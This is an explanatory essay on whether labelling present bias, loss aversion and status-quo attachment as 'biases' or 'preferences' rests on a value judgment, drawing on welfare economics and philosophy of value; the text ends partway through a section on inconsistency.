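# Is it a value judgment to call a choice a bias or a preference?

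## Three patterns of choice that can be read as errors or as preferences

Behavioural economics studies how people actually choose, using experiments and records of real decisions. Much of its research concerns departures from a standard model in which a person has one stable ranking of options and always takes the highest-ranked one available. Three departures are especially well known. People take small rewards now over larger ones soon, weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and stick with what they have even when switching takes no money or effort.

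Economists and psychologists often call all three patterns "biases", meaning systematic influences on choice that count as errors by some standard. But one can also describe each pattern as a genuine preference, meaning a ranking of options that counts in deciding what is good for the chooser or what the chooser really wants. For example, someone who turns down a favourable bet may be misjudging it, or may hate losing.

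The difference matters because economists ordinarily infer a person's welfare (how well the person's life goes for that person) from the person's choices. In an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, Norma would choose a salad over a sandwich, so standard welfare economics concludes that she is better off with the salad. That inference is safe only if her choice expresses a preference. If an error produced the choice, she may be better off with the sandwich.

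### Present bias

The usual model of the first pattern adds up a person's enjoyment at different dates and gives the present a special place:

U = u(0) + β · [δ·u(1) + δ²·u(2) + δ³·u(3) + …]

Here u(0) is enjoyment now and u(t) is enjoyment t periods from now. δ represents steady impatience, which reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. β applies once to all future enjoyment, however distant. The present gets no special weight when β equals 1, and economists call a β below 1 present bias.

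Suppose a period is a week, δ is 1 and β is 0.7. If the person is offered 100 units of enjoyment now or 120 next week, she compares 100 with 0.7 × 120 = 84 and takes the 100. If she is offered 100 in 52 weeks or 120 in 53 weeks, she compares 0.7 × 100 = 70 with 84 and chooses the 120. After 52 weeks, the second offer has become identical to the first, so if she may choose again, she takes the 100.

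The units have to be enjoyment and not money. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias*, a person who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however impatient she is. Better evidence therefore comes from things people consume on the spot. In a 2007 experiment by McClure, Ericson, Laibson and colleagues, 60 percent of very thirsty subjects took juice now over twice as much in five minutes, but only 30 percent took juice in 20 minutes over twice as much in 25 (summarised in the lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*). Chores show the same pattern in reverse. In an earlier paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Nearly everyone asked in February would pick the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1 most people would put the work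 off.

Steady impatience cannot produce this. A person who discounted enjoyment by 1 percent for each day of delay would give enjoyment a year away only 0.99^365, or under 3 percent, of the weight they give enjoyment today. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that nobody cares that little about next year, so noticeable impatience over a day or a week suggests something like β.

So β describes what the person does. There are then two ways to say how well she does by it. In the error model her welfare is the same sum with β set to 1, and β is a distortion that creeps in between what she wants and what she picks. Taking 100 now instead of 120 next week costs her 20. In the preference model her welfare at the moment of choice is U itself, β included. Enjoyment now really does matter more to her, and by taking the 100 she comes out 16 ahead. Both models use the same U to predict her behaviour, so they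 agree about every choice she will ever make, including the change of plan. (Whether changing one's plans is itself proof of error is a matter of dispute.)

O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the first model as a measure of welfare, while granting that economists have no agreed criterion. Bernheim objects that the same formula also fits a different story, in which people find happiness by living in the moment and over-intellectualise decisions about the future. The mistake would then be the plan made in advance, and the person who takes the 100 would be correcting it. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, describe someone who picks kale over ice cream for tomorrow but ice cream over kale for today. Another theory is that her preferences stay the same, but temptation makes it unpleasant to refuse ice cream that is within reach. Because several theories fit, Ericson and Laibson use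 the term "present focus" rather than "present bias", which would assume that the behaviour is a mistake.

### Loss aversion

People tend to judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, often what they already have. Loss aversion means that they give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

A coin toss pays 150 on heads and costs 100 on tails. If losses and gains count equally, it is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 100 = +25 on average. A person who counts each unit lost as two values it at ½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25, so she refuses. On the error model, the first calculation measures her welfare, and refusing leaves her 25 worse off on average. On the preference model, the second calculation measures her welfare, because losing 100 would be as bad for her as winning 200 would be good. By refusing, she avoids a bet worth −25 to her.

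Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, put both models into one expression. A person chooses an amount x of some good and has money y left for everything else. She picks the combination that maximises

u(x) + y + v(x, r)

where u(x) is the value of the good considered by itself and v(x, r) is the extra sense of gain or loss from comparing x with the reference point r. Her welfare is

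u(x) + y + π · v(x, r)

where π is 0 if loss aversion is a bias and 1 if it is a preference. Nothing in the first expression depends on π. A researcher could therefore record every purchase she makes, estimate u and v exactly, and still have no value for π. Reck and Seibold accept this and describe π as a normative judgment that whoever evaluates the policy has to make.

### Status-quo attachment

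The third pattern is a tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing state of affairs. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines it in nearly those words and stipulates that "bias" here carries no implication of irrationality. A simple model gives the existing option a bonus, s. The person changes only if

u(new) > u(old) + s

With u(old) = 50, u(new) = 55 and s = 10, she stays put.

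People have many ordinary reasons to keep their current arrangement, such as the cost of switching, the unfamiliarity of the alternative and the effort of reconsidering. To test whether people still favor the status quo without these reasons, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students saw the options presented neutrally, while others saw the same options with one presented as the current arrangement. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and must invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the status-quo versions, the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four, and students were told that the taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant.

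Under the neutral framing, 32 percent of students chose municipal bonds. The share was 47 percent among students told that their great-uncle had left them municipal bonds, and 21 percent among those told he had left them something else. The groups were small (the 47 percent was nine students out of 19), but the pattern recurred across most of the questions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions and estimated that an option's share when it is the status quo is about 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times its share under the neutral framing. An option that 25 percent of people would choose under the neutral framing would therefore get about 38 percent as the status quo.

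Another of their questions comes close to measuring s directly. Students played the head of a consulting firm choosing between an older office building and a better-placed newer one, with the new landlord covering moving costs. Those who started in the old building would give up about 10 percent of the rent, on average, to move to the new one. Those who started in the new building wanted a cut of about 22 percent to go back. Samuelson and Zeckhauser took the midpoint, roughly 16 percent, as the "true" value of the better building. That makes s about 6 percent of the rent, more than a third of that value. But calling the midpoint true already treats s as a distortion. If attachment is a preference, the better building is truly worth about 10 percent to someone in the old building and about 22 percent to someone in the new one.

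Some of the measured effect may still be ordinary prudence. In a question about dividing a road-safety budget, 52 percent chose a 70–30 split when it was current policy, while 18 percent chose it from a neutral list. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that a student could reasonably assume someone had chosen the existing split for good reason. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. They found the effect again for the budget, the investments and a choice between college jobs. It mostly disappeared for the colour of a newly ordered car, where switching only requires telling the dealer and the result is certain. This is consistent with people imagining costs and risks in the other scenarios, though the original study did find an effect for car colour.

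Any tendency to stay that such reasons don't explain can be read in the same two ways as before. In the error model, welfare is u alone, so a person who stays at 50 when she could have had 55 loses 5. In the preference model, she also values the fact that something is already hers, or already there, so staying is worth 60 to her and moving is worth 55.

In 1985, the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with a sweeter version that had won blind taste tests by a wide margin. Customers revolted, and Nebel notes that they objected to the withdrawal of the old formula, not to the taste of the new one. An analyst who thinks that only taste matters in a soft drink will say they made a mistake out of loyalty. Another will say that they wanted the old Coke and that the blind test hid what they cared about.

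### The same choices, two accounts of welfare

In all three cases, a single formula predicts the choice. The models differ only in how much of that formula they include in the person's welfare.

| Pattern | What predicts the choice | Error model of welfare | Preference model of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Later enjoyment counts at β = 0.7 | β = 1; taking 100 now over 120 next week loses 20 | β = 0.7; taking 100 now gains 16 |
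| Loss aversion | Losses count double | Losses count once; refusing the coin toss forgoes 25 | Losses count double; refusing avoids a loss of 25 |
| Status-quo attachment | The existing option gets a bonus s = 10 | No bonus; staying at 50 instead of 55 loses 5 | Bonus included; staying gains 5 |

More observations of the same kind would not help to choose between the models in each pair, because both predict the same choices. In an example invented by Bernheim, two economists, Norman and Norma, accept the same model of how people choose. People set aside every option that scores too low on one scale, u, and from the rest take the option that scores highest on a second scale, s (a different quantity from the bonus above). Norman thinks that u measures how good an option is for the person and s how eye-catching it is, so people settle for the most conspicuous option that is good enough. Norma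 thinks that u measures how eye-catching an option is and s how good it is, so people pick the best of the options they notice. Their daughter Felicity thinks that both scales measure things people want. The three agree about how people behave but disagree completely about who is better off. They could ask people how happy they are, but Bernheim suspects that reported happiness would rise with both scales, because attractive options tend to be noticeable.

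*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) shows how hard it is to rule out preferences for being too strange to take seriously. If people can have preferences about features of the situation, such as what else was on offer or how they chose, an apparently inconsistent pair of choices becomes consistent, because the person never chose between the same two things twice. Limits on what people may care about would restore the inconsistency, but Bernheim finds useful limits difficult to justify.

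### What depends on the label

Advice is the simplest case. Suppose a friend who dreads losing asks whether to take the coin toss. A good adviser would talk her into taking the bet if her dread is a bias, but if it is a preference, that would push her towards something that is bad for her.

Defaults, which apply unless a person acts, raise the issue on a larger scale. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied a retirement scheme for American college teachers with some 850,000 members. Each year, members could change the split of new contributions between bonds and shares at no cost, but only 28 percent of those surveyed had ever done so. An employer who thinks that many members have a poor split could reset it and let anyone who objects change it back. This would help the members if their attachment to the old split is an error, but take away something they value if it is a preference. The case for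 error looks fairly good here, because only one member in three thought that the original split had been an informed choice.

Whether a choice is called a bias or a preference can determine whether there is any case for a tax. Rasmusen (2012) describes Gruber and Kőszegi's argument that cigarette taxes can make smokers themselves better off. The argument assumes that smokers are present-biased and that their welfare should be judged from the standpoint of their earliest self. In Reck and Seibold's model, the ideal tax to correct for loss aversion equals the size of the distortion if loss aversion is a bias, and is zero if it is a preference.

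However, the case for a policy does not always depend on whether a choice is called a bias or a preference. Reck and Seibold apply their model to Germany, where workers are about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they reach the official "normal" age than the pattern at surrounding ages would predict. They treat that age as a reference point, so that working past it feels like a loss of leisure. A subsidy for retiring later is well worth having if this feeling is a bias, but much less so if it is a preference. In the simplest version of the model, raising the normal age improves welfare either way, because it corrects retirement that comes too early if the feeling is a bias and spares people a sense of loss if it is a preference. The published version, Reck and Seibold (2026), claims this for local increases in the age, while the effect of financial incentives remains ambiguous.

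The policies depend on what it means to help someone. In an example from Bernheim, Norman orders lunch for a meeting a week away. He may order one thing if asked at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, and another at four, when he is hungry. A colleague who wants to order what Norman would want has to decide which of these choices to follow. The question is whether anyone can sort such influences on choice into biases and preferences without making a value judgment, that is, a claim of one's own about what is good, bad or reasonable.

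## What would make the label a value judgment

"Value judgment" can mean two things, and only one of them raises a problem for the word "bias". Ernest Nagel (1961), in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, illustrated the distinction with anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, which makes it worse at keeping a steady temperature. The normal number is slightly vague, because it varies with age and altitude, so an investigator has to judge whether her evidence about a particular animal amounts to anaemia. Nagel calls this a characterising judgment, because it measures a case against a recognised standard. If the investigator adds that anaemia is a bad thing, she makes an appraising judgment, which approves or disapproves. She has to judge that the animal is anaemic before she can deplore its anaemia, but she can make the first judgment without the second.

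Everyday words often describe and evaluate at the same time. Someone who calls a pump inefficient or a survey respondent irrational is usually finding fault as well as describing. Nagel admitted that separating description from evaluation can be awkward in practice, but saw no good reason to think it impossible.

If the standard is the sum with β set to 1, the person who chooses 100 units of enjoyment now over 120 next week falls 20 short of the best she could have done. This is a characterising judgment, which even someone who thinks the standard is a poor one can check. Saying that she made a mistake is an appraising judgment, because it adds the claim that this standard is the right measure of how well she did.

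With anaemia, the appraisal hardly matters, because nobody proposes a standard by which a shortage of red blood cells is good health. Present bias does have a rival standard, which keeps β in the sum, and by that standard the same choice leaves her 16 ahead. Two people can agree on both calculations and still disagree about whether she made a mistake, so their disagreement must be about which standard to use.

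One could avoid the issue by using "bias" for any systematic departure from a benchmark. In *Bias*, Thomas Kelly allows for a use of the word that carries no criticism, as when people call a coin biased because it lands heads too often. Nebel uses "status quo bias" in a similarly neutral way. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognising a non-critical sense. But even if there is one, it doesn't help an adviser or a government, because calling a choice biased in that sense doesn't show that it is a mistake or justify taxing it for the chooser's own good.

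### The chooser's standard and the classifier's

Some judgments of error look like plain reports. Nagel discusses an anthropologist who asks whether a religious ritual increases fertility, as the people who perform it intend. She judges the ritual by the community's aim, so she can find that it fails without caring whether anyone has more children. In the same way, an economist might report that a worker fell short of her own standard because she wanted to save a tenth of her pay and saved nothing.

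Mongin (2006) gives a test for telling such reports from value judgments in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*. A statement is a value judgment if it uses an evaluative word and the speaker sincerely asserts the evaluation. An actor who recites Hamlet's lines makes none of Hamlet's judgments. Someone who says "I prefer Burgundy to Bordeaux" ranks Burgundy higher, while someone who says "Dan prefers Bordeaux to Burgundy" only reports Dan's ranking. By this test, "she thinks that taking the 100 was a mistake" is a report about her, but "taking the 100 was a mistake" is the economist's own judgment, even if she would agree with it.

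It is easiest to see that a classifier is judging by their own standard when the chooser rejects that standard. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, imagines Theresa, a doctor torn between becoming a wealthy specialist and treating the poor in an Indian village. She wants the decision to be her own and is repelled by the idea of tossing a coin. An economist who heard Putnam lecture objected that this wish is irrational. If nothing in Theresa's mind yet favours either life, he argued, accidental influences will eventually push her towards one, and she has no reason to prefer those to a coin. Putnam answers that she wants to live by reasons she accepts, and that nobody can accept a reason because a coin came up heads. He adds that the economist appealed to nothing Theresa valued and treated his own values as ones she was unreasonable to reject.

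Judging a choice by the chooser's own standard is not always enough to avoid a value judgment, because people often have more than one such standard. The person who planned in February to do her unpleasant work on April 1 wants to put it off when that morning comes. Both the plan and the wish are hers, and an economist can report each as a fact. But if he says that the plan was her real standard and the wish a lapse, he has to explain what made it so.

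Even when the chooser has a single clear standard, using it to decide what is good for her requires a further assumption. The ritual's failure to raise fertility does not show that the community would be better off with more children. A miser can fall short of his own standard by buying a good dinner, but to conclude that the dinner was bad for him, one must hold that a person's own standards determine what is good for him. Many people believe this, but it is itself a claim about what is good for people.

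### Words that describe and evaluate together

Nagel's approach depends on being able to state the descriptive part of a judgment by itself. Putnam denies that this is always possible. His main example is "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher very cruel has criticised the teacher, yet a historian can use the same word to explain why a regime provoked rebellions. Putnam argues that the word can't be split into a description, "causes deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval, because the description picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons caused great pain before anaesthesia but usually weren't cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam concludes that to use the word discerningly, one has to be able to take up, at least in imagination, the evaluative point of view behind it.

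Mongin thinks "rational" is what philosophers call a "thick" word, one that both describes and evaluates. Economists give it a fairly definite descriptive meaning, enough to make predictions with, but calling a choice rational also praises it.

Description looks easier to separate from evaluation in "bias" than in "cruel". The formula with β = 0.7 describes the pattern without evaluative words, and a researcher with no opinion about patience could use it to find every instance. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't show that describing the three patterns requires a value judgment. The separation is harder for "error", because one would need a description that picks out all the mistakes and nothing else without using words such as "properly" or "should".

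Davis (2018), in *Behavioral economics and the positive-normative distinction*, argues that behavioural economists overlook this. They tend to present their own theories as describing how people choose, and standard rational choice theory as describing how people ought to choose. But they also recommend "nudges", changes to how a choice is set up that are meant to offset people's biases and so make them better off. Davis concludes that their explanation of behaviour already relies on a standard of welfare. The argument is convincing about the word "bias", but less so about the explanation as a whole. If economists dropped the word and kept the formula, they would predict the same choices, though they would no longer have a reason to nudge anyone.

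Putnam also makes the broader claim that even physics presupposes values, since physicists choose between theories partly for their simplicity and coherence. If values of this kind counted, every scientific statement would rest on a value judgment, whether it was about biases or electrons. The narrower claim worth arguing about is that "bias", unlike "electron", depends on a view of what is good for people or how they ought to reason.

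### How far values reach into the science

Alexandrova (2018), in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls findings with this kind of dependence "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers must decide what well-being is before they can measure it. "Present bias makes people worse off" would be another.

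Following Nagel, economists could turn mixed claims into conditional ones, such as "if welfare is the sum with β = 1, then taking the 100 leaves her 20 worse off". An economist who says this takes no position on what welfare is. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose what goes after the "if". Researchers could use the community's own idea of well-being, but its members disagree. They could consider every theory, but there are too many, including some on which well-being is a meditative state or knowledge of God. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but evaluative questions keep coming up during the research, and what scientists learn helps to answer them. For instance, psychologists who have seen what institutions do to orphans have reason to count attachment as part of a child's well-being.

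Peters (*Values in science*, 2020) thinks conditional claims survive these objections. Scientists could adopt the majority's view of well-being, report how many people hold each view, or pick a definition simply because nobody has studied it yet. Whoever makes the value judgments could also ask scientists for advice.

Peters seems right that an economist can study these choices without deciding what welfare is. The table in the previous section, for example, gives a gain or loss under each model. But an economist who says only what would follow if β = 1 were the standard has not yet called the choice a bias. To call it one, or to advise the person on that basis, he has to claim that β = 1 is the standard.

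Alexandrova also warns that researchers may not notice the values they rely on. She describes a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation means. Researchers can likewise stop asking what makes a pattern an error once "bias" becomes its ordinary name.

How much of economics depends on such judgments is a separate matter. Mongin sets out four positions:

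- **Strong neutrality:** economists should make no value judgments in their professional work. Lionel Robbins defended this view in the 1930s.
- **Weak neutrality:** economists may make a few, which are easy to spot and to separate from the facts. Paul Samuelson and other founders of modern welfare economics worked this way.
- **Weak non-neutrality:** economists may make value judgments, but these are neither few nor easy to spot, and some cannot be separated from the facts. This is Mongin's own view.
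- **Strong non-neutrality:** value judgments run through all of economics. Mongin's example is Gunnar Myrdal.

Mongin argues that some of economics is evaluative and some is not. A count of supermarkets or tons of cement contains no evaluative word. Robbins wanted to keep ethics out of economics, but that would not make economics neutral, because "rational" is an evaluative word that does not belong to ethics.

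Work on loss aversion and status-quo attachment offers some support for each of the two moderate positions. Reck and Seibold confine the value judgment to a single number, π, that any reader can change, as one would expect under weak neutrality. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser's "true" value for the better office building rests on the same kind of judgment, though it looks like a routine step in the arithmetic. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, describes a related danger, that economists may openly state which theory of well-being they favour, then use a measure that is easier to collect and sometimes moves in the opposite direction.

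### The argument in three premises

The case for treating the label as a value judgment can now be put as an argument:

- **P1.** The choices fit both an error model and a preference model.
- **P2.** To pick one of these models is to apply a standard of what counts as the person doing well or reasoning well.
- **P3.** No non-evaluative fact fixes which standard applies.
- **Conclusion.** The label "bias" or "preference" rests on a value judgment.

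A choice that one model allows and the other rules out would refute P1. None of the three patterns includes such a choice, because the models in each pair share a formula. One could instead argue that some preferences are impossible, for example that nobody could really want an option because it came first on a list, but Bernheim found such limits on preferences hard to defend. P1 is only about choices, so it doesn't establish the conclusion on its own. A person's beliefs, or what she says afterwards, might still distinguish the models.

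P2 would be false if one could choose between the models without any view about doing well or reasoning well. Scientists often prefer a theory because it is simpler or predicts better, but here both models share the same predictive theory. A more promising idea is to identify biases by their cause, as doctors identify an infection by its bacterium. Suppose researchers used brain scans to trace every present-biased choice to a single circuit. They could then define "bias" as whatever that circuit produces and apply the word without thinking about welfare.

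But someone who believes that people flourish by living in the moment could accept all the scans and say that the circuit is working properly. Calling it a malfunction requires a view of what the circuit is supposed to do. A biologist could base that view on fact, such as the effect for which natural selection favoured the circuit. But what helped someone's ancestors have children may not be good for her, so we would still have to decide whether to correct for the circuit's influence.

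The argument depends mostly on P3. To refute it, one would need a fact that people can establish without making a value judgment and that settles which standard applies without relying on one. It is easy to find facts that meet only one of these conditions. One can establish that a person regrets a choice by asking her, but her regret shows that the choice was wrong only if her later mood deserves more trust than her earlier one. The fact that her "true self" would have chosen differently might settle which standard applies, but to establish it one has to decide which self is the true one. Inconsistency, false belief and the wishes of a better-informed version of the person are more serious candidates.

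Some philosophers hold that being good for a person just is some natural fact, such as how much pleasure she feels. If they are right, a natural fact does fix the right standard, and P3 is false as it stands. But the argument needs only a weaker version of P3, that nobody can work out which standard applies from non-evaluative facts alone. An economist who measured everyone's pleasure perfectly would still have to be persuaded that pleasure is what makes a life go well. The weaker version is related to David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

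### Whether a value judgment can be right

The three-premise argument concerns what the label rests on, and leaves open whether a judgment of that kind can be correct. People often say "that's a value judgment" to mean that there is no right answer. Mongin reports that many economists assume that only mathematical and factual claims can be discussed rationally. Franco connects the mid-twentieth-century case for value-neutral science, including Nagel's, with the then-popular theory that value judgments express emotions or commands rather than describe anything. The three-premise argument doesn't depend on that theory.

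The philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case that tests this. A man cares about pain and pleasure in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he will mind the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays.

Sharon Street has defended the man's preference, though most people's first reaction is that it is irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies to Street, and the dispute is partly about which details to add to the story. If at midnight the man regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict.

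Proximus, another of Parfit's characters, is closer to ordinary life. He cares more about the near future than the distant future, and would rather have intense pain later than mild pain now. *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) defends the view that a mere difference in timing cannot affect what it is rational to prefer. If this view is correct, a β below 1 is an error, whatever the person thinks of it. Three accounts of what "irrational" means differ on what it means for such a view to be correct.

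A realist holds that there is a truth about whether Proximus is irrational that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. On this view, people who disagree about him disagree about a fact, as they might about the age of a rock, but they have no instrument to settle it.

A subjectivist holds that the word reports someone's attitudes. In the simplest version, "Proximus is irrational" means "I disapprove of choosing as Proximus does". The statement is true if the speaker does disapprove, and she can get it wrong by misreading her own feelings.

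An expressivist holds that the speaker is voicing an attitude rather than reporting one, as "ouch" voices pain without stating that the speaker is in pain. In Allan Gibbard's version, someone who calls a choice irrational expresses acceptance of a system of norms that rules it out. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), he describes this state of mind as something like a plan. His example is that belief in natural selection is warranted for people today but wasn't for Hume, who lacked the evidence. To say so is roughly to plan to believe in natural selection given today's evidence, and not to believe in it given Hume's.

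Subjectivism and expressivism are easy to confuse because both explain the label in terms of attitudes. Suppose Ann and Ben watch a thirsty person choose a small glass of juice now over one twice the size in five minutes. Ann says, "That was irrational." Ben says, "No, it wasn't."

According to the simple subjectivist, Ann has said that she disapproves and Ben has said that he doesn't. Both statements are true, and each could accept the other's without changing their mind, so on this view they don't disagree. According to the expressivist, Ann has voiced a norm against taking the small glass and Ben has voiced one that permits it. Nobody can coherently accept both norms for the same situation, so Ann and Ben do disagree, even though neither has said anything about their own psychology. This fits how people talk about such cases. If Ben replied, "Yes, I can see that you disapprove," Ann would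 think he had missed her point.

The difference affects the three-premise argument. If "irrational" only reported the speaker's attitudes, a psychological fact about the speaker would make the label true, and applying it would only report what someone values. The argument's conclusion would then fail, but Ann's remark would be about Ann, which counts against this view. A subjectivist could say instead that the word reports the chooser's attitudes. That again raises the problem of the person who makes one plan in February and has a different wish in April.

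Expressivism accounts for the disagreement but has trouble with conditionals. Someone who says "if that was irrational, a tax on it would help" has not accepted any norm against the choice, yet "irrational" seems to mean the same thing there as when Ann uses it, and expressivists have to explain how. Gibbard allows that a normative belief can restrict plans without being a complete plan, which he can use in an answer.

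None of the three accounts makes the label arbitrary. A realist thinks one side in a dispute over the label has the facts about rationality wrong. A subjectivist allows that people can be mistaken about the attitudes they report. An expressivist can criticise a norm, give reasons for a different one and call the better one correct. Gibbard himself treats which theory of goodness is correct as a substantive question that the meaning of "good" does not settle.

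Evidence can also support a value judgment without proving it. Alexandrova quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who points out that scientific theories don't follow logically from observations either, though observations support some theories better than others. Similarly, the college teachers' doubts about their original split between bonds and shares don't prove that staying with it was an error, since a person can become attached to something chosen carelessly. But the doubts do make that judgment easier to defend.

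## Inconsistency as the mark of error

Looking for inconsistency is probably the most popular way to tell biases from preferences. A logician can show that two statements contradict each other without knowing whether either is true. If two choices could contradict each other in the same way, an economist could find biases by looking for contradictions, without any view about what is good for the chooser. Inconsistency would then be a non-evaluative fact that distinguishes biases from preferences, and P3 would be false.

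Treating inconsistency as the mark of error also suits a well-known view of reason. David Hume thought that even someone who would sooner see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger need not be unreasonable. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Both accept that no preference is irrational on its own, but only moderate Humeans think that some sets of preferences are irrational together. The usual example is a violation of transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A.

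### Which options count as the same

Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. His example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But offered a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument in steps much like these:

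1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences run in a circle, yet they seem rational.
3. The circle disappears if we describe his options more finely. "Home" is really two outcomes, staying at home when the alternative was Rome and staying at home like a coward. He ranks them first and last, with Rome and mountaineering in between.
4. A finer description can remove any circle. If every such description is acceptable, transitivity forbids nothing.
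5. So there must be a limit. Either some differences are too slight to make two outcomes distinct, or rationality requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in those ways.
6. Both limits imply that certain preferences are irrational on their own, which no Humean can accept.
7. A moderate Humean must therefore become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Step 4 is easy to check. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. We can split A into two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The person then ranks "A when the alternative is B" first, followed by B, C, and "A when the alternative is C". This works for any A, B and C.

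Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, applies the trick to a less sympathetic case. Herb is buying shares and wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Herb seems confused, but he can split Fiat into two outcomes, as Maurice did with home.

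We can accept Maurice's explanation and reject Herb's only if we adopt what Broome calls a rational requirement of indifference. Under such a requirement, Fiat shares might count as the same thing whatever is next to them on the list, so Herb may not prefer them in one case to the other. Broome would let Maurice keep his distinction if refusing the mountains really is cowardly, since that makes staying at home worse, but this is a judgment about what is worth caring about.

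It can also be hard to decide whether to count two outcomes or one. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after turning down the real ones. Transitivity cannot determine whether that feeling is a good enough reason to count two outcomes.

### Good manners and extra options

Amartya Sen reached a related conclusion from examples about manners. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, retell his example of a guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Adding an apple that she leaves in the basket reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, which violates the standard consistency conditions in economics. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's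 invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because he has learned something about his host from the offer.

Nothing is wrong with either person's choices. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura show how to repair the theory by listing the choices that a norm forbids, such as taking the only apple in a basket, and asking whether the person picks the best of what remains. The polite guest passes this test. But the method works with almost any list that leaves something to choose, so one could just as well excuse her with a rule against taking an apple when there is a pear beside it. Bossert and Suzumura say they are not recommending every such norm.

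Sen's examples show that choices alone are not enough to establish inconsistency. They do not by themselves show that the economist has to make a value judgment, because she could ask whether the guest follows a rule about last apples, and the answer would be a fact about the guest. The stronger claim, that somebody has to judge which differences matter, depends on Broome's argument and on people like Herb, who sincerely care about a difference that doesn't seem to deserve it.

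### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the best-known case of apparent inconsistency in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

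When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent of students chose the certain programme, compared with 22 percent when they were described in terms of deaths. Each student saw only one version, so no one was observed giving inconsistent answers. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched from the certain programme to the gamble had they read about deaths instead.

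Tversky and Kahneman attribute the switch to a change in the reference point. When the outcomes are described as people "saved", readers tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. When the outcomes are described as people who will "die", readers tend to start from no deaths and count losses. Losing 600 people feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than a certain 400.

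Tversky and Kahneman call the two problems "effectively identical", and they are identical in who lives and who dies, but Broome's recipe works here too. Someone who prefers the certain programme when it is described in terms of lives saved, and the gamble when the programme is described in terms of deaths, could claim that the two descriptions refer to different outcomes. An official might feel that she is rescuing 200 people in one case and condemning 400 in the other. To answer her, one has to say that her feelings about the wording should not decide what happens to 600 people. That is a moral claim rather than a description, even though hardly anyone would disagree with it.

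Sen's tea party suggests a different defence. Perhaps some students took the word "die" as a hint that whoever wrote the question thought badly of the programme. This is less likely because they had instructions to treat the estimates as exact. Whether they read the word this way is a question of fact, and an experimenter could ask them.

### Which of two conflicting choices is wrong

Even when everyone agrees which options are the same, inconsistency does not show which choice is mistaken. If a witness testifies that a traffic light was red at the moment of a crash, and later testifies that it was green at that moment, at least one statement is false, but the court needs other evidence to find out which.

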